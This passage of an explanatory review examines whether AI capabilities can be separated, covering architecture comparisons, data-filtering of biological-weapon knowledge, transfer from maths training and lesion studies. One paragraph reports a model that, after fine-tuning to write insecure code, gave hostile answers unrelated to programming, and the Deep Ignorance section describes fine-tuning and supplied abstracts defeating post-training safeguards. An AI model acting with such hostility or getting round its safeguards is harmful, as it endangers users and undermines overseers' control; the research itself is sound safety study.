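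The hybrid was still weaker on questions that require combining information from several documents. On one such test, HotpotQA, with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, it scored 42.2 and the transformer scored 48.6. But in another version with different filler text around the relevant passages, the hybrid led 44.0 to 37.3. Waleffe and colleagues also found that small changes in prompt wording affected the hybrid more than the transformer. It's therefore hard to say whether the weakness is in combining information or in ignoring certain kinds of irrelevant text.

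The results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, come closest to testing whether one ability depends on another. After 1.1 trillion tokens of training, Mamba-2 scored 29.2, not far above the 25 expected from guessing, and the transformer scored 46.3. The researchers then tested both models without showing them the choices, by measuring the probability each model assigned to the full text of each answer. Mamba-2 scored 38.2 and the transformer 39.2. The two models apparently knew about the same amount, but Mamba-2 was bad at connecting an answer in the prompt to its letter.

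More training separated two abilities that had seemed to go together, without any change in network design. With less training, Mamba-2 did poorly on both multiple-choice questions and the phone-book task, which suggested that both depended on the same ability. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, its gap with the Transformer on standard MMLU shrank from 17 points to 1.4, but it still couldn't use a long phone book.

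Developers have since built much larger hybrids. Allen-Zhu lists two from 2025: Falcon-H1 (32 billion parameters), which combines Mamba-2 with attention, and Qwen3-Next (80 billion), which combines Gated DeltaNet with attention. The recall problem of 2024 is therefore a poor guide to current models with state-space layers, unless they have no attention.

### Adding parameters without adding computation

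A standard transformer layer applies attention, then a block of units that processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. The total parameters include all the experts, while the active parameters include only those the model uses for a given token. Adding experts increases the total parameters but requires little extra computation per token. Models without experts are called dense.

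*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) found that adding experts to a model helps much more with memorising than with reasoning. In the memorising task, models trained on a phone book and then had to recall numbers without seeing it, so the numbers had to be stored in their parameters. The number of entries a model could memorise depended on its total parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with only 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the reasoning task, models had to find the shortest path between two points in an unfamiliar network of 50 points. Accuracy there depended mostly on active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

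The paper's mathematical results suggest why. For memorising, the router can divide the material among the experts. If it splits a million items evenly among 100 experts, each expert only has to store 10,000, and the model uses one or two experts to recall any item. In the path problem, a single list of numbers has to hold information about many connections at once, and adding experts doesn't make that list longer. The researchers proved that if the list is too short, a one-layer network can't solve the problem with any number of experts. Real models have many layers, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

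The researchers saw a similar pattern after training models on about 63 billion tokens of general or mathematical text. Scores on factual questions rose with the total number of parameters. On commonsense and mathematics benchmarks, mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models with the same total number of parameters.

How mixture-of-experts models compare with dense models at reasoning depends on what is held equal, so the results don't show that memorising more makes a model reason worse. At equal perplexity, the mixture-of-experts models were better than dense models at factual questions and about equal at reasoning. With active parameters fixed, adding experts kept improving recall, while the gains in reasoning levelled off. Developers care a lot about computing costs, so they would often compare models with similar active parameters. In that comparison, switching from a dense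 design to experts would probably improve a model's recall of virology facts more than its ability to reason through a new experiment, although the paper tested neither.

### Adding computation without adding parameters

Looped transformers, which some researchers call recurrent-depth models, pass their internal results through the same layers several times before predicting the next token. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) states that looping separates the depth of computation from the number of parameters.

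In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) first tested looping on simple problems. When adding 32 three-digit numbers, a one-layer network got essentially no sums right. A network that applied one layer 12 times got 99.6% right, almost as many as a network with 12 separate layers. They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens, with a 24-layer, one-billion-parameter model as the baseline.

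| Model | Perplexity | Factual recall | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, used once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, used twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, used once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, used six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
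| 24 layers, pushed to be alike | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

The simple reasoning tasks include working out *d* from "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b". A model that used four layers six times did better at these tasks than one with 24 separate layers, but was much worse at recalling facts. The mathematics results were less consistent. A model that used 12 layers twice beat the baseline, but one with the same number of parameters that looped only its middle layers scored 28.3, slightly below the baseline.

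For the model in the last row of the table, Saunshi and colleagues kept all 24 layers separate but added a term to the training objective that pushed successive groups of four layers to be similar. The model beat the baseline at both factual recall and reasoning, with almost the same perplexity. So the looped models probably recalled fewer facts because they had fewer parameters, and good reasoning didn't require giving up recall. The improvement depended on the settings, since a weaker push lowered the simple reasoning score to 42.5.

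Together, the studies of mixture-of-experts and looped models suggest that stored knowledge depends mainly on how many parameters a model has, and reasoning more on how much computation it applies to each token. Making a dense transformer bigger increases both parameter count and computation per token, which may be part of the reason that knowledge and reasoning scores correlate so strongly across existing models. If so, wider use of either design would weaken the correlation.

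### Artificial tasks for single abilities

Ordinary benchmarks mix several skills together, which makes it hard to tell what a change of design has affected. Allen-Zhu's 2025 paper uses five artificial tasks, each meant to measure one ability:

- reasoning depth, where the model follows a chain of links for a given number of steps without writing the steps down;
- reasoning breadth, where it traces many dependencies at once;
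- knowledge capacity, or how many facts from invented biographies it stores per parameter;
- knowledge manipulation, where it does multi-step arithmetic from memorised tables; and
- language structure, where it learns a grammar with nested rules.

For most of these tasks, the networks had at most 12 layers, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. All designs trained on identical data for the same number of steps. At first, Mamba-2 did best on the two knowledge tasks, and the transformer did best on depth and grammar. Gated DeltaNet beat the transformer on breadth. Gated linear attention was the weakest overall.

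Allen-Zhu then added a small component called a Canon layer, which mixes each token's internal numbers with those of the three tokens before it and increases the parameter count by about half a percent or less. With this layer, the transformer's reasoning depth increased two to four times, its breadth by 30%, and its knowledge capacity by 10% to 15%. Gated linear attention went from following one link to following four, and overtook Mamba-2. Its poor multi-step reasoning in the first comparison therefore came from a small missing component rather than a basic limit of the design.

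The Canon layers improved all five abilities at once, probably because all five tasks require passing information between neighbouring tokens. A layer that does this well would help with each task separately, so the simultaneous improvement doesn't show that the abilities are coupled.

Once every design had Canon layers, the linear models stored about 40% more knowledge than the transformers, but the transformers could follow chains two to four times as long. Allen-Zhu says the linear models had plenty of memory, and attributes their shallower reasoning to errors that build up as they compress and retrieve information. He also says the results measure how quickly each design learns a skill, not what it could learn with unlimited training. In the knowledge task, for instance, each network saw every biography 100 times, and the differences between designs shrink when that number rises to 1,000.

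### Larger runs, and what they leave open

A later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series (Allen-Zhu, 2026) tests whether these findings hold for real text. It covers 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one to two trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter run costs roughly $100,000, which helps explain why such comparisons are rare. With Canon layers, even gated linear attention had a higher average score than the transformers on 13 standard benchmarks at every size. But when the models had to find a birth year in just 500 tokens of background text, every linear model did worse than the transformers of the same size.

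The leaderboard studies also have this problem, because the standard benchmarks mostly test stored knowledge and skills that need only a short input. A general factor calculated from them could rank a linear model above a transformer without reflecting a large difference in recall.

Allen-Zhu also gave the models a simple two-step question. Three sentences state people's birth years, three more say that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the model has to give one of the second group's birth years. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but mostly lost this advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. By contrast, a tiny 12-layer transformer trained on the artificial chain task had followed four links. That network had trained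 on nothing else, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that training data mattered more for this skill than network design or size. Allen-Zhu recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining.

Even these models are small by commercial standards, and it's hard to predict how their differences would change at larger scale. Mamba-2's gap on MMLU nearly disappeared with more training, but its difficulty with phone-book lookup remained. The benefit of Canon layers for transformers was hard to see at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but clear in every comparison at a trillion tokens or more. Allen-Zhu's 2026 runs stopped before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could widen or narrow any of the gaps.

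Neither of Allen-Zhu's studies included a diffusion model, which refines a whole block over several rounds instead of producing it from left to right. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* mentions one system, LaDiR, that refines blocks of internal reasoning this way. The network inside a diffusion model can still use attention, so the limit on copying wouldn't necessarily apply, but there is no good reason to assume the model's other strengths would match an ordinary transformer's.

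The comparisons also provide almost no evidence about dangerous capabilities. The closest is probably PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about biomedical research, on which Waleffe and colleagues' Mamba-2 model scored 75.2, the hybrid 69.8 and the transformer 69.2. One such benchmark can't show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A hybrid would presumably be better than a pure state-space model at finding a security flaw that depends on two distant parts of a large program, since it can look up exact details, but this is a guess based on phone-book lookup tests. None of these studies withheld a subject such as biology from the training data of two different designs and compared the effects on their other abilities.

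## Training experiments: can one skill be learned without another?

Researchers have tested whether one ability depends on another by training models without the material for one of them. They have done this with artificial puzzles, where they decide which skill builds on which, and with language models, where nobody knows the dependencies in advance.

### A task made of smaller tasks

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies when a developer can train a narrow model from scratch without also training it on everything else. It uses a puzzle based on parity, which is 1 if a group of bits contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

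Each input starts with control bits that mark which subtasks are on, followed by task bits. Each subtask depends on its own fixed positions among the task bits, and the network has to learn those positions from examples. If several subtasks are on, the answer is the parity of the bits at all their positions.

A small version has two subtasks and eight task bits. Subtask A depends on positions 1, 4 and 6, and subtask B depends on positions 2, 3 and 8. Positions 5 and 7 affect neither subtask. The task bits are 10110010.

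| Control bits | Subtasks on | Bits that matter | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 01 | B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 11 | A and B | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

The last answer, 1, is also the parity of the two answers above it, 0 and 1. A network that can already do A and B therefore has little left to learn, while one trained only on strings of the last kind has to find all six positions at once.

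The real experiment had 64 task bits and four subtasks of four positions each, so the composite task depended on 16 positions. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that computes parity from only 15 of the 16 positions is right half the time, the same as guessing, so its errors provide almost no information about how to improve.

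Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple subtasks and the composite. Of these, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the composite alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples, even though these networks saw about five times as many composite examples as those trained on the mixture.

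The networks in these runs had two hidden layers (layers between input and output). With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 learned the composite from the mixture, compared with 27 of 40 with two, and they took much longer. The difference in the number that learned could be chance (*p* is about 0.07), but the difference in speed was large, and a further check suggested that the extra parameters weren't the cause. Two layers probably help because the first computes the four simple parities and the second combines them. This can't fully explain why the mixture helps, because even the one-layer networks, which have no second layer to do the combining, learned faster from the mixture than networks did from the composite alone.

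In this puzzle, learning the composite task seems to depend on the simple subtasks, but not the reverse. Networks learned the subtasks first, and without the subtasks they never learned the composite.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that nobody has to train a self-driving car on a broad collection of text. Parity is close to a worst case. A language model that has learned half of English grammar predicts text better than one that has learned none, so it can improve gradually and probably depends less on learning easier material first.

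### Learning in order without dependence

A model can acquire skills in a fixed order without any of them helping it learn the next, so the order alone doesn't show that one skill is a prerequisite for another. The experiment with synthetic biographies relies partly on order to infer a prerequisite.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the parity puzzle with no composites, so exactly one subtask is on in each example. In one setting, the most common subtask appears about 13 times as often as the fifth most common.

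They represent each skill as a function that equals 1 or −1 when its subtask is on and 0 when it is off. Because no two subtasks are ever on together, the product of any two of these functions is always zero, and the total error splits into a separate term for each skill. In their model, each skill then grows along its own S-shaped curve:

*R*/*S* = 1 / (1 + *c* · exp(−2*ηpST*))

Here *R* is the strength of the skill after training time *T*, *S* is its full strength, *η* is the learning rate, *p* is the skill's share of the training data, and *c* depends on how strong the skill was at the start. No other skill's strength appears in the formula. If two skills start out equally weak and one has a thirteenth of the other's share of the data, it takes thirteen times as long to learn, and it can seem to appear suddenly, well after the other has been learned.

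The researchers assumed this independence in their equations, so the equations can't prove that real networks behave the same way. But they also trained an ordinary two-layer network. After they adjusted one constant to fit its first skill, the formula predicted when the network would learn the other four. They report an equivalent timing result for a transformer.

Learning order can therefore be evidence against a prerequisite, if the model learns the supposed prerequisite second, but it can't establish that one skill requires another. To establish that, researchers have to withhold the earlier skill, as Michaud and colleagues did.

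The share *p* also links otherwise unrelated skills. If a developer adds more of one subject but keeps the total amount of training the same, every other subject gets a smaller share and takes longer to learn. Filtering experiments have the opposite problem, because removing one subject gives the others a larger share. If the other abilities don't decline, the extra training may have hidden some of the damage.

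### Entanglement that depends on chance

A network can learn two unrelated skills and still store them in the same places. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, each with three simple subtasks and their composite. They then tried to keep one composite and remove the other by pruning, or deleting, some of the network's neurons.

They worked out how much the error on the wanted task changed when they deleted each neuron on its own, then deleted neurons in order, starting with the ones that mattered least. They then trained the network on the wanted task for another 1,000 steps. That is too few steps to learn the composite from scratch, so if the network recovered, some of the original machinery must have survived.

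After pruning as far as the wanted task allowed, the researchers could often still recover some of the unwanted one. The amount they could recover varied with the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters. Pruning separated the two families of tasks cleanly in some networks but not in others, even though the design and training tasks were the same. If chance alone can change how entangled two skills are, finding them entangled in one trained model is weak evidence that they will be entangled in the next, even with the same architecture.

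The researchers could also separate the skills on purpose. They trained a network for 10,000 more steps on the wanted task, with a penalty added to its error. To compute the penalty, they took the square root of the sum of squared weights for each neuron and added up the results. Weights of 3 and 4 add 5 to the penalty if they belong to one neuron, but 7 if they belong to two, so concentrating the weights in few neurons lowers the penalty. After this training, the researchers couldn't recover the unwanted composite at any level of pruning.

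In a real language model, the skills looked spread across the network. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to specialise it in predicting Python code. After some further training, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python. If the model has a set of "Python neurons", they didn't find it with this method. They also didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so this experiment can't show whether narrowing the model removed its other abilities.

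Pruning required less data than training a small Python model from scratch to the same accuracy. A developer who already has a general model would therefore probably prune it to make a narrow one, and would then have to check which other abilities remained.

### When evolved networks split into parts

Biologists ask a similar question about living things, which have distinct organs and brain regions. They call a network modular if it consists of densely connected clusters with few connections between them. Nobody can watch modularity evolve in nature, so researchers simulate it. They start with random networks, copy the best ones with random mutations, and repeat for thousands of generations.

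In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) argued that changing goals make networks modular. They evolved networks while repeatedly switching between goals that combined the same subgoals in different ways. In one task, a network received eight pixels as input, and the goal alternated between detecting patterns on both the left and right sides and detecting one on either side. The networks reportedly evolved a module for each side and a small final part that combined their outputs, and only the final part had to change when the goal did. Networks with a constant goal didn't become modular. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) later developed a simple mathematical model of the effect, which may also explain why changing goals can speed up evolution.

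Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks on the same eight-pixel task without changing the goal. They selected some networks for accuracy alone, and others for accuracy and short connections, because real nerve fibres use energy and take up space. They measured modularity with a score, *Q*, that compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network.

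| After 25,000 generations | Accuracy only | Accuracy and short connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (*Q*) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |

In a further test, networks that had become perfect at detecting a pattern on both sides had to switch to detecting one on either side. The networks with a connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for those without one. When the switch was from either side to both, the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations.

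Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each level of modularity and found perfect ones at many levels, including low ones. So accuracy alone didn't favor networks that separated the two halves of the task, even though the halves could be solved separately. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reports that, without a connection cost, networks also didn't become hierarchical, even when the task was.

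The evidence that changing goals makes networks modular is weaker. A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, tried to repeat the pattern-recognition experiment from 2005. *Introduction - what is modularity, and why should we care?* reports that the networks stayed non-modular under many different settings, whether or not the goal changed. The team didn't copy the original method exactly, and it didn't repeat a second experiment with logic circuits. It suggests that repeated switching between the same two goals may favour networks fine-tuned for that one switch, which needn't be modular. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) also found no increase in modularity in simulated gene networks with alternating targets, under any combination of settings.

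These networks were tiny, many with fewer than twenty units, and they evolved by mutation, whereas language models learn by small calculated adjustments. The AI Safety Camp team also notes that modern networks seem to develop some modular structure without any explicit connection cost. But as with pruning, a penalty on weights or connections led a network to separate functions it could otherwise have mixed. A developer could add such a penalty for efficiency, and the resulting model might store its skills more separately than current ones do.

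### Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a real counterpart to the invented model D, which was retrained without biology texts. They trained several transformer language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all of the data and filtered out text related to biological weapons for the others.

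The filter flags documents that contain two or more terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The stronger version deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a short final stage that uses higher-quality text. The weaker version does the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it deletes only the flagged documents that a small model classifies as really about dangerous biology, which removed 4.96% of that stage's documents. Training on the filtered data repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

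To measure the missing knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original test right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that hides the choices and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models with the best existing safeguards added after training.

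The filtering had no observed effect on unrelated abilities. The tests covered physical common sense, everyday inference, predicting the last word of a passage, and 53 subjects outside biology. None required a model to write a program, so the result doesn't quite show that a model can code without knowing biology, though it makes this likely.

To check whether the knowledge was missing, the researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the leading safeguard of that kind, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and hadn't learned to withhold it.

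The resistance has limits, because 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps isn't many, and that anyone who can run a hundred could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP project, which produced the text they used, reportedly cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

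Filtering also left the models able to use dangerous facts that someone else supplied. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract first. Like the invented model D with a search tool, they could still read and lacked only the facts. Some safeguards added after training blocked this use of supplied facts, but fine-tuning combined with the abstracts defeated every defence the researchers tried.

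In another experiment, the researchers added false biology to the training data, expecting it to lower the scores further, but fine-tuning on the false documents often raised them. They suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit patterns in the questions, so small changes in these scores may have nothing to do with knowledge.

The models were also small and not trained to follow instructions, and the questions tested recall of facts, not the ability to plan laboratory work. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology and chemistry that the filter leaves in. If so, training on the same filtered data would separate the two abilities less well in that model.

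### Does training on mathematics improve other abilities?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer the opposite way, by adding training in one subject and measuring performance in others. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, and trained it further on mathematics problems only, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and the training rewarded correct final answers.

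| Benchmark | Subject | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
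| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Spotting made-up claims | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods improved mathematics by similar amounts, but their effects on other subjects were very different. Programming scores rose 11 points with reinforcement learning and fell 8 points with supervised fine-tuning. An engineer who saw only one of the models might conclude that mathematics and programming compete or that they help each other, depending on the model. Whether the two skills improve together therefore depends partly on the training procedure, which is part of the architecture in the wider sense.

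The damage from supervised fine-tuning also occurred without a large gain in mathematics. Huan and colleagues trained another model on shorter solutions without a long chain of reasoning. It gained only 3 points on AIME 2024, but its score for following instructions still fell to 41.4.

The researchers also compared more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found the same pattern across different sizes and families. They gave each model a transferability index, the average percentage gain on other benchmarks divided by the average percentage gain on mathematics. An index of 100 means that the model improved as much on the other benchmarks as on mathematics.

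This index is very sensitive to benchmarks where the original model scored badly. The planning score rose from 10.7 to over 65, a gain of more than 500%, while the other three reasoning benchmarks rose by less than 40% each. Recomputed from the individual scores, the index for the four non-mathematical reasoning benchmarks is about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for supervised fine-tuning. Without the planning test, it falls to 15 and roughly 0. So there was some transfer from mathematics to science and programming under reinforcement learning, but much less than the headline index suggests. (The paper also gives the reinforcement-learning model an average of 60.0 on these four benchmarks, though its scores average 51.0.)

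The planning gain may come from better-formatted answers rather than better planning. A base model often fails to give its answer in the form that a test expects, and any training on questions with definite answers could fix that. The reverse probably happened on HaluEval. It is normally a yes-or-no test, so a model that guessed would get about half the answers right. The supervised model's score of 2.3 suggests that it mostly failed to give a usable answer, so it may still have the ability that the test is meant to measure.

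Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning transfers better than supervised fine-tuning because it changes the model less. Reinforcement learning changed the model's word predictions much less than supervised fine-tuning did. The predictions that changed most were for logical words such as "But" and "So", which are useful in any subject. Their measurements of internal activity support this explanation less well. On mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 for reinforcement learning and 19.2 for supervised fine-tuning. But on tasks that don't require much reasoning, where the two models' scores differed most, the shifts were almost the same, at 36.9 and 38.2.

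Both models' pretraining data also included text on all of these subjects, so training on mathematics may have made it easier for them to use programming skills they already had. A model pretrained without any programs might gain nothing from the same training.

### Training that changes tendencies

Filtering training data has worked much less well against unwanted behaviour than against unwanted knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies from 2025 that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model doesn't need precise information to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. It can pick up such tendencies from many kinds of text, while a particular fact about a virus appears in only a few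 documents. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the results so far.

Narrow training can also shift a broad tendency. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It didn't develop this behaviour when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security.

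The fine-tuning made GPT-4o more likely to write hostile text, which it could presumably already do, so this is a change in propensity rather than capability. The result therefore doesn't show that programming skill is coupled to any other skill, even if the new tendency lowers the model's scores on unrelated tests.

### What makes a skill easy to withhold

A developer can withhold hazardous biology from a model because the facts appear in a small and recognisable part of the training data. The stronger filter deleted about one document in twelve, and the researchers deliberately deleted too much rather than too little. General reasoning is not confined to one part of the data, because proofs, programs, legal arguments and repair manuals all give practice in working through steps. A filter that removed all of them would leave a model with little ability of any kind.

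The mathematics experiment supports the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the science score by 15 points and the programming score by 11, but the medical score by less than 3. This is plausibly because medical questions depend more on facts, which practice on mathematics would not teach. However, the experiment used only one model, and the tests differ in other ways too.

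When one skill is a prerequisite for another, the dependence runs one way. Withholding facts about viruses from a model's training doesn't harm its reasoning or the other skills that depend on reasoning. Withholding the reasoning would damage virology, programming and most other subjects together, much as leaving out the simple parities made the composite impossible to learn. It is therefore much easier to build a model that is expert at programming but lacks virology than one that is expert at virology but can't reason about anything else.

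Michaud and colleagues leave open how far reasoning can be divided into separate skills. A general model might consist of many separate mechanisms for different tasks, in which case a developer could in principle copy only the ones for programming into a small model. Or it might rely on one general method, in which case it would be hard to make a narrow model that performs as well. These possibilities resemble Epoch AI's contingent and deep worlds, and a training experiment could help distinguish them. A developer could leave all mathematics and programming out of pretraining and see how well the model reasons about law or history. If it reasons as well as a model trained with that material, its reasoning in those subjects is separable from mathematics and programming. If it does much worse, the subjects share something that models learn best from mathematics and programs.

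## Removing one capability from a trained network

Training experiments show whether a model needs one ability to learn another, but not whether it still needs the first after training. To test this, researchers disable part of a trained network and measure which abilities get worse.

### The logic of lesions

The method comes from the study of brain damage. In 1957, William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a man who, after brain surgery, could no longer form lasting memories but could still hold a short string of digits in mind. When damage harms one ability and spares another, the result is called a single dissociation. It is fairly weak evidence that the two abilities are separate, because forming lasting memories might be harder than holding digits in mind, so that any large enough injury would affect memory formation first.

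In 1969, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient with the opposite pattern, who could repeat only a digit or two but had normal long-term memory. Together, the two cases make a double dissociation, in which one lesion harms ability A and spares ability B, while another does the reverse. A difference in difficulty can't explain both cases, since each ability would have to be harder than the other.

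Networks are easier to study this way than brains, because a researcher can choose exactly which units to disable, restore them, and try others. However, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that setting units to zero can impair the network for reasons unrelated to their importance, probably because later layers rarely receive a zero from them in normal use. Researchers can instead replace a unit's activity with its average or with its activity on a different input.

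### Superposition and redundancy

A layer of a network represents its input as a list of numbers, one for each unit. If each feature, such as "this text is about viruses", had its own unit, deleting that unit could remove the feature and leave the rest alone. But a network can store more features than a layer has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many units, which researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent from any given text, so they rarely interfere with each other.

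Suppose a layer has two units and stores three features: A as (0, 1), B as (−0.87, −0.5) and C as (0.87, −0.5). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's activity by the feature's number for that unit and adds the results. If only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If the next layer ignores negative readings, it detects only A.

Now suppose a researcher wants to remove B. Switching off the first unit makes B and C identical, and switching off the second deletes A completely but leaves B at 0.75. Erasing B's whole pattern from the layer removes B but also lowers the readings for A and C from 1 to 0.75, so no option removes B alone.

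In a layer with thousands of units, two randomly chosen patterns barely overlap, so erasing one has almost no effect on the others. But an ability like virology presumably draws on many patterns. Erasing 400 random patterns from a layer of 4,096 units would weaken the others by about 10% on average.

If disabling a unit does no harm, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature the unit responds to. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that disabling a single unit in a small language model hardly changed its predictions, even when the unit clearly responded to a particular feature. Training had spread the feature over many units, so the others made up for the loss.

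### Do language and reasoning use different units?

In people, language and reasoning are largely separate. Some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* describes three brain networks distinct from the language network, which handle mathematics and logic, reasoning about other people's thoughts, and reasoning about physical objects.

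Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this distinction to language models. They separated formal linguistic competence, such as knowledge of grammar, from functional competence, which includes the reasoning and world knowledge needed to use language well. A model with formal competence but little functional competence could write fluently but reason badly.

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a language network inside language models. They borrowed a brain-imaging method that finds language areas by comparing activity on sentences with activity on material such as lists of made-up words. Disabling the units they found significantly impaired the models on language tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). Extending the method to reasoning gave mixed results. *Are formal and functional linguistic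 mechanisms dissociated in language models?* argues that the language impairment could come from disabling a few outlier neurons rather than a language network, in which case other abilities might have suffered just as much.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* deals with much of this objection by measuring the damage to every kind of task. For each of 46 tasks, the researchers disabled the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most and tested the model on the other 45. The table averages the results over six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

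| Neurons disabled | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disabling each group of neurons mainly impaired its own kind of task, a pattern called a double dissociation. The separation was clearest for language and weakest for physical and social reasoning. Code fell in the same group as arithmetic and logic, so trying to remove one of these from such a model would probably damage the others.

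Tasks of the same kind also share vocabulary, so the neurons might only be responding to words about people or objects. To check this, the researchers examined GPT-2, an old and much weaker model that can represent such words but failed the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. The divisions between kinds of reasoning therefore seem to appear only in models that can do the tasks.

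Brains and language models both have this organisation, but that isn't enough evidence for the paper's suggestion that it may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems. All six models learned from text that people wrote, so brains and these models aren't independent cases in the way that bats and birds are for flight. The models are also all of the same general type, and a different design might not be organised this way.

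Removal can also show that two abilities are coupled. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports lesions targeting theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, in 20 models. These lesions generally also harmed pragmatic reasoning, the ability to understand what a speaker intends beyond the literal words.

### Writing harmful text and recognising it

A language model can write harmful text, refuse to write it, explain why a request is harmful, or detect that it is. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the lesion method to test whether these four abilities depend on the same weights (parameters).

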